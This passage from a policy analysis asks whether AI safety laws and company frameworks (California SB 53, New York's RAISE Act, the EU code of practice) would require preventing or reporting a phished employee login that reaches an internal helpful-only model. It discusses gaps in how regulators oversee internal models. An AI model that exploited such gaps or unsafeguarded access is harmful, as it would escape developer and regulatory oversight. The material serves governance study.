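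Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, one amendment limited some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm". Another removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, although contractors can also be the first to notice a shared login.

An earlier text from the New York State Senate covered theft, malicious use or unauthorised access involving a model's weights if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. That text was still about weights, but someone who runs a model through a stolen account is arguably making malicious use of them.

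New York may find it easier in practice to widen the definition again. The office that administers the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements and will recommend changes to the law in annual reports from 2028. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions every year, but these determine which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents.

### The European Code of Practice

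The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to comply. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

Its security duty lists access separately from release and theft. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from an association of security professionals, describes a requirement for adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's life to prevent "unauthorized releases, access, or theft". Tomas's employer would therefore have to protect against the intrusion even though the intruder took no weights. Signatories must also consider the models they use, not only those they sell. They choose when to run extra tests, and may choose to do so when there is a change in who can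 use a model.

A harder question is whether the Act covers the helpful-only model at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the relevant articles. The Act's rules for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. This may not require a public release, because an explanatory passage treats a model as being on the market once the company builds it into a system that it puts into service. Another article defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the company's "own use". An internal coding agent would probably count as a system put into service.

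The Act might not cover a helpful-only model, so legal protection may be least certain for the models with the fewest safeguards. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and Kwon and Casper give models built for safety research as an example. If Tomas's team used the helpful-only version solely to study dangerous capabilities, the company could claim the exemption. If staff also used it for commercial work, the claim would be much weaker.

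If the model is covered, the company may have to report the intrusion. Kwon and Casper note that reportable incidents under the code include "serious cybersecurity breaches", even when the company never releases the model. Delaney and colleagues report deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Tomas's employer would have to decide whether three days of access to one account was serious. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting easier to accept.

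The table applies each text to the three days in Tomas's account.

| Text | Must the company prevent it? | Must a risk report cover it? | Must it report the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No, the security promise covers weights | No specific duty | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Partly, through access controls for exempt users | Only if its protections departed from their description; next report due in 3–6 months | No outside deadline |
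| OpenAI's framework | Yes, as a general aim | No specific duty | No set deadline |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not specifically | No specific duty | No set deadline |
| SB 53 | Only if the company's own framework promises it | Only if the company counts it as a risk of internal use; confidential summary every three months | No; 15 days if it had qualified |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework promises it | As in California | No; 72 hours if it had qualified |
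| EU code | Yes, if the Act covers the model | The security measures, possibly; the intrusion, unclear | Yes, if it is a serious breach; 2–15 days |

### A reporting template that would catch it

The most useful text for Tomas's case is a template with no legal force. Delaney and colleagues wrote it for the internal-use reports that California, New York and the EU expect, because the laws let companies decide most of what those reports contain. The template doesn't cover outside hackers, but a company that followed it would still disclose most of what a regulator would need to know about this intrusion.

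The template applies to any internal model that poses more risk than everything the company has released, so it would cover every helpful-only version of a leading model. The company makes a safety case, a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe.

A significant, unforeseen security incident should prompt a new safety case. Within 14 days, the company should send a full update if the incident largely undermines the old argument, or a narrower one if it undermines only part of it. Otherwise the company reports every three months. Under this scheme, a regulator would probably hear about Tomas's account within about two weeks of its discovery, even if nobody had been hurt.

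The template's counts of people at each level of access would also help. For Tomas's employer, the number of people who can use models with reduced safety filters would show how many accounts could have given an intruder access to the same model.

Other items apply directly to phishing. Companies would report whether they train staff to recognise it and whether employees who think someone is targeting them can report it confidentially. They would also describe their limits on how much each user can request, any security breaches, and how they handled those breaches.

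All of this would go in a confidential annex, separate from the material on misbehaving models. Delaney and colleagues compare it to penetration tests, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses, because companies rarely publish those results either. The advice is sensible because a public list of who can reach helpful-only models would help phishers choose their targets. The annex needs good protection for the same reason. Both state laws require the agencies that receive internal-use reports to limit who can see them.

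The template could easily mention outsiders explicitly. Its question about whether controls prevent misuse by an employee would also need to cover misuse by someone else using that employee's login.

### Why regulators might still not know

Even a better definition of an incident would work only if companies applied it. Kwon and Casper describe three general gaps in how the laws deal with internal models, and each could hide a case like Tomas's.

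First, the laws' scope is unclear. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A helpful-only model that a few dozen researchers use for two weeks may not qualify, even though one stolen account is enough to expose it.

Timing is another problem because companies can change internal models continuously, while the state laws rely on quarterly reports and on the company's own view of which changes matter. Staff could open an endpoint in January and close it in February, between two reports.

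Regulators also have few independent ways to check. Users, researchers and journalists examine released models but not internal ones. California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying evidence. Large developers will have to register with New York, but the registration won't show which models they run. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data.

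The state laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents. That could be valuable, because in all five earlier incidents the public learned what had happened from someone other than the developer. But the same narrow definition would apply if an outsider reported Tomas's case.

Federal law adds little so far. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Kwon and Casper analysed in January 2026, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Its main penalty applies when a company deploys a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A model that an intruder uses on the developer's servers has arguably never left the developer's custody. Three federal agencies issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026, but it created no duty to report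 a stolen account.

The state duties could also weaken. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump had recently issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Both state laws let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state designates the federal rule as equivalent or stricter.

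### Do ordinary cybersecurity laws fill the gap?

A company might argue that AI laws don't need to cover a phished login because other laws already do. Using someone's account without permission is generally a crime, whatever the intruder asks the model. The EU's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to investors. The RAISE Act expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

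Both state AI laws require a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which could include NIST's general guidance on logins and sessions.

This reply is fairly convincing about prevention. Tomas's account needs the same protection as an account at a bank, and security staff don't need an AI-specific law to know that they should replace six-digit codes with hardware keys. A general standard is less likely to specify which accounts should have access to a helpful-only model, or for how long.

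The law is weaker on disclosure. If Tomas's stored conversations are about virus protocols, the intruder may have seen almost no personal data, so the company might not have to report the breach to a data protection authority. Even if it did, the report would be about whose personal details the intruder could see. The authority might never learn that the account reached a helpful-only model, or what the model had answered. The securities rule would not require a developer with no listed shares to tell investors, and a large listed developer might decide that a single account was not material.
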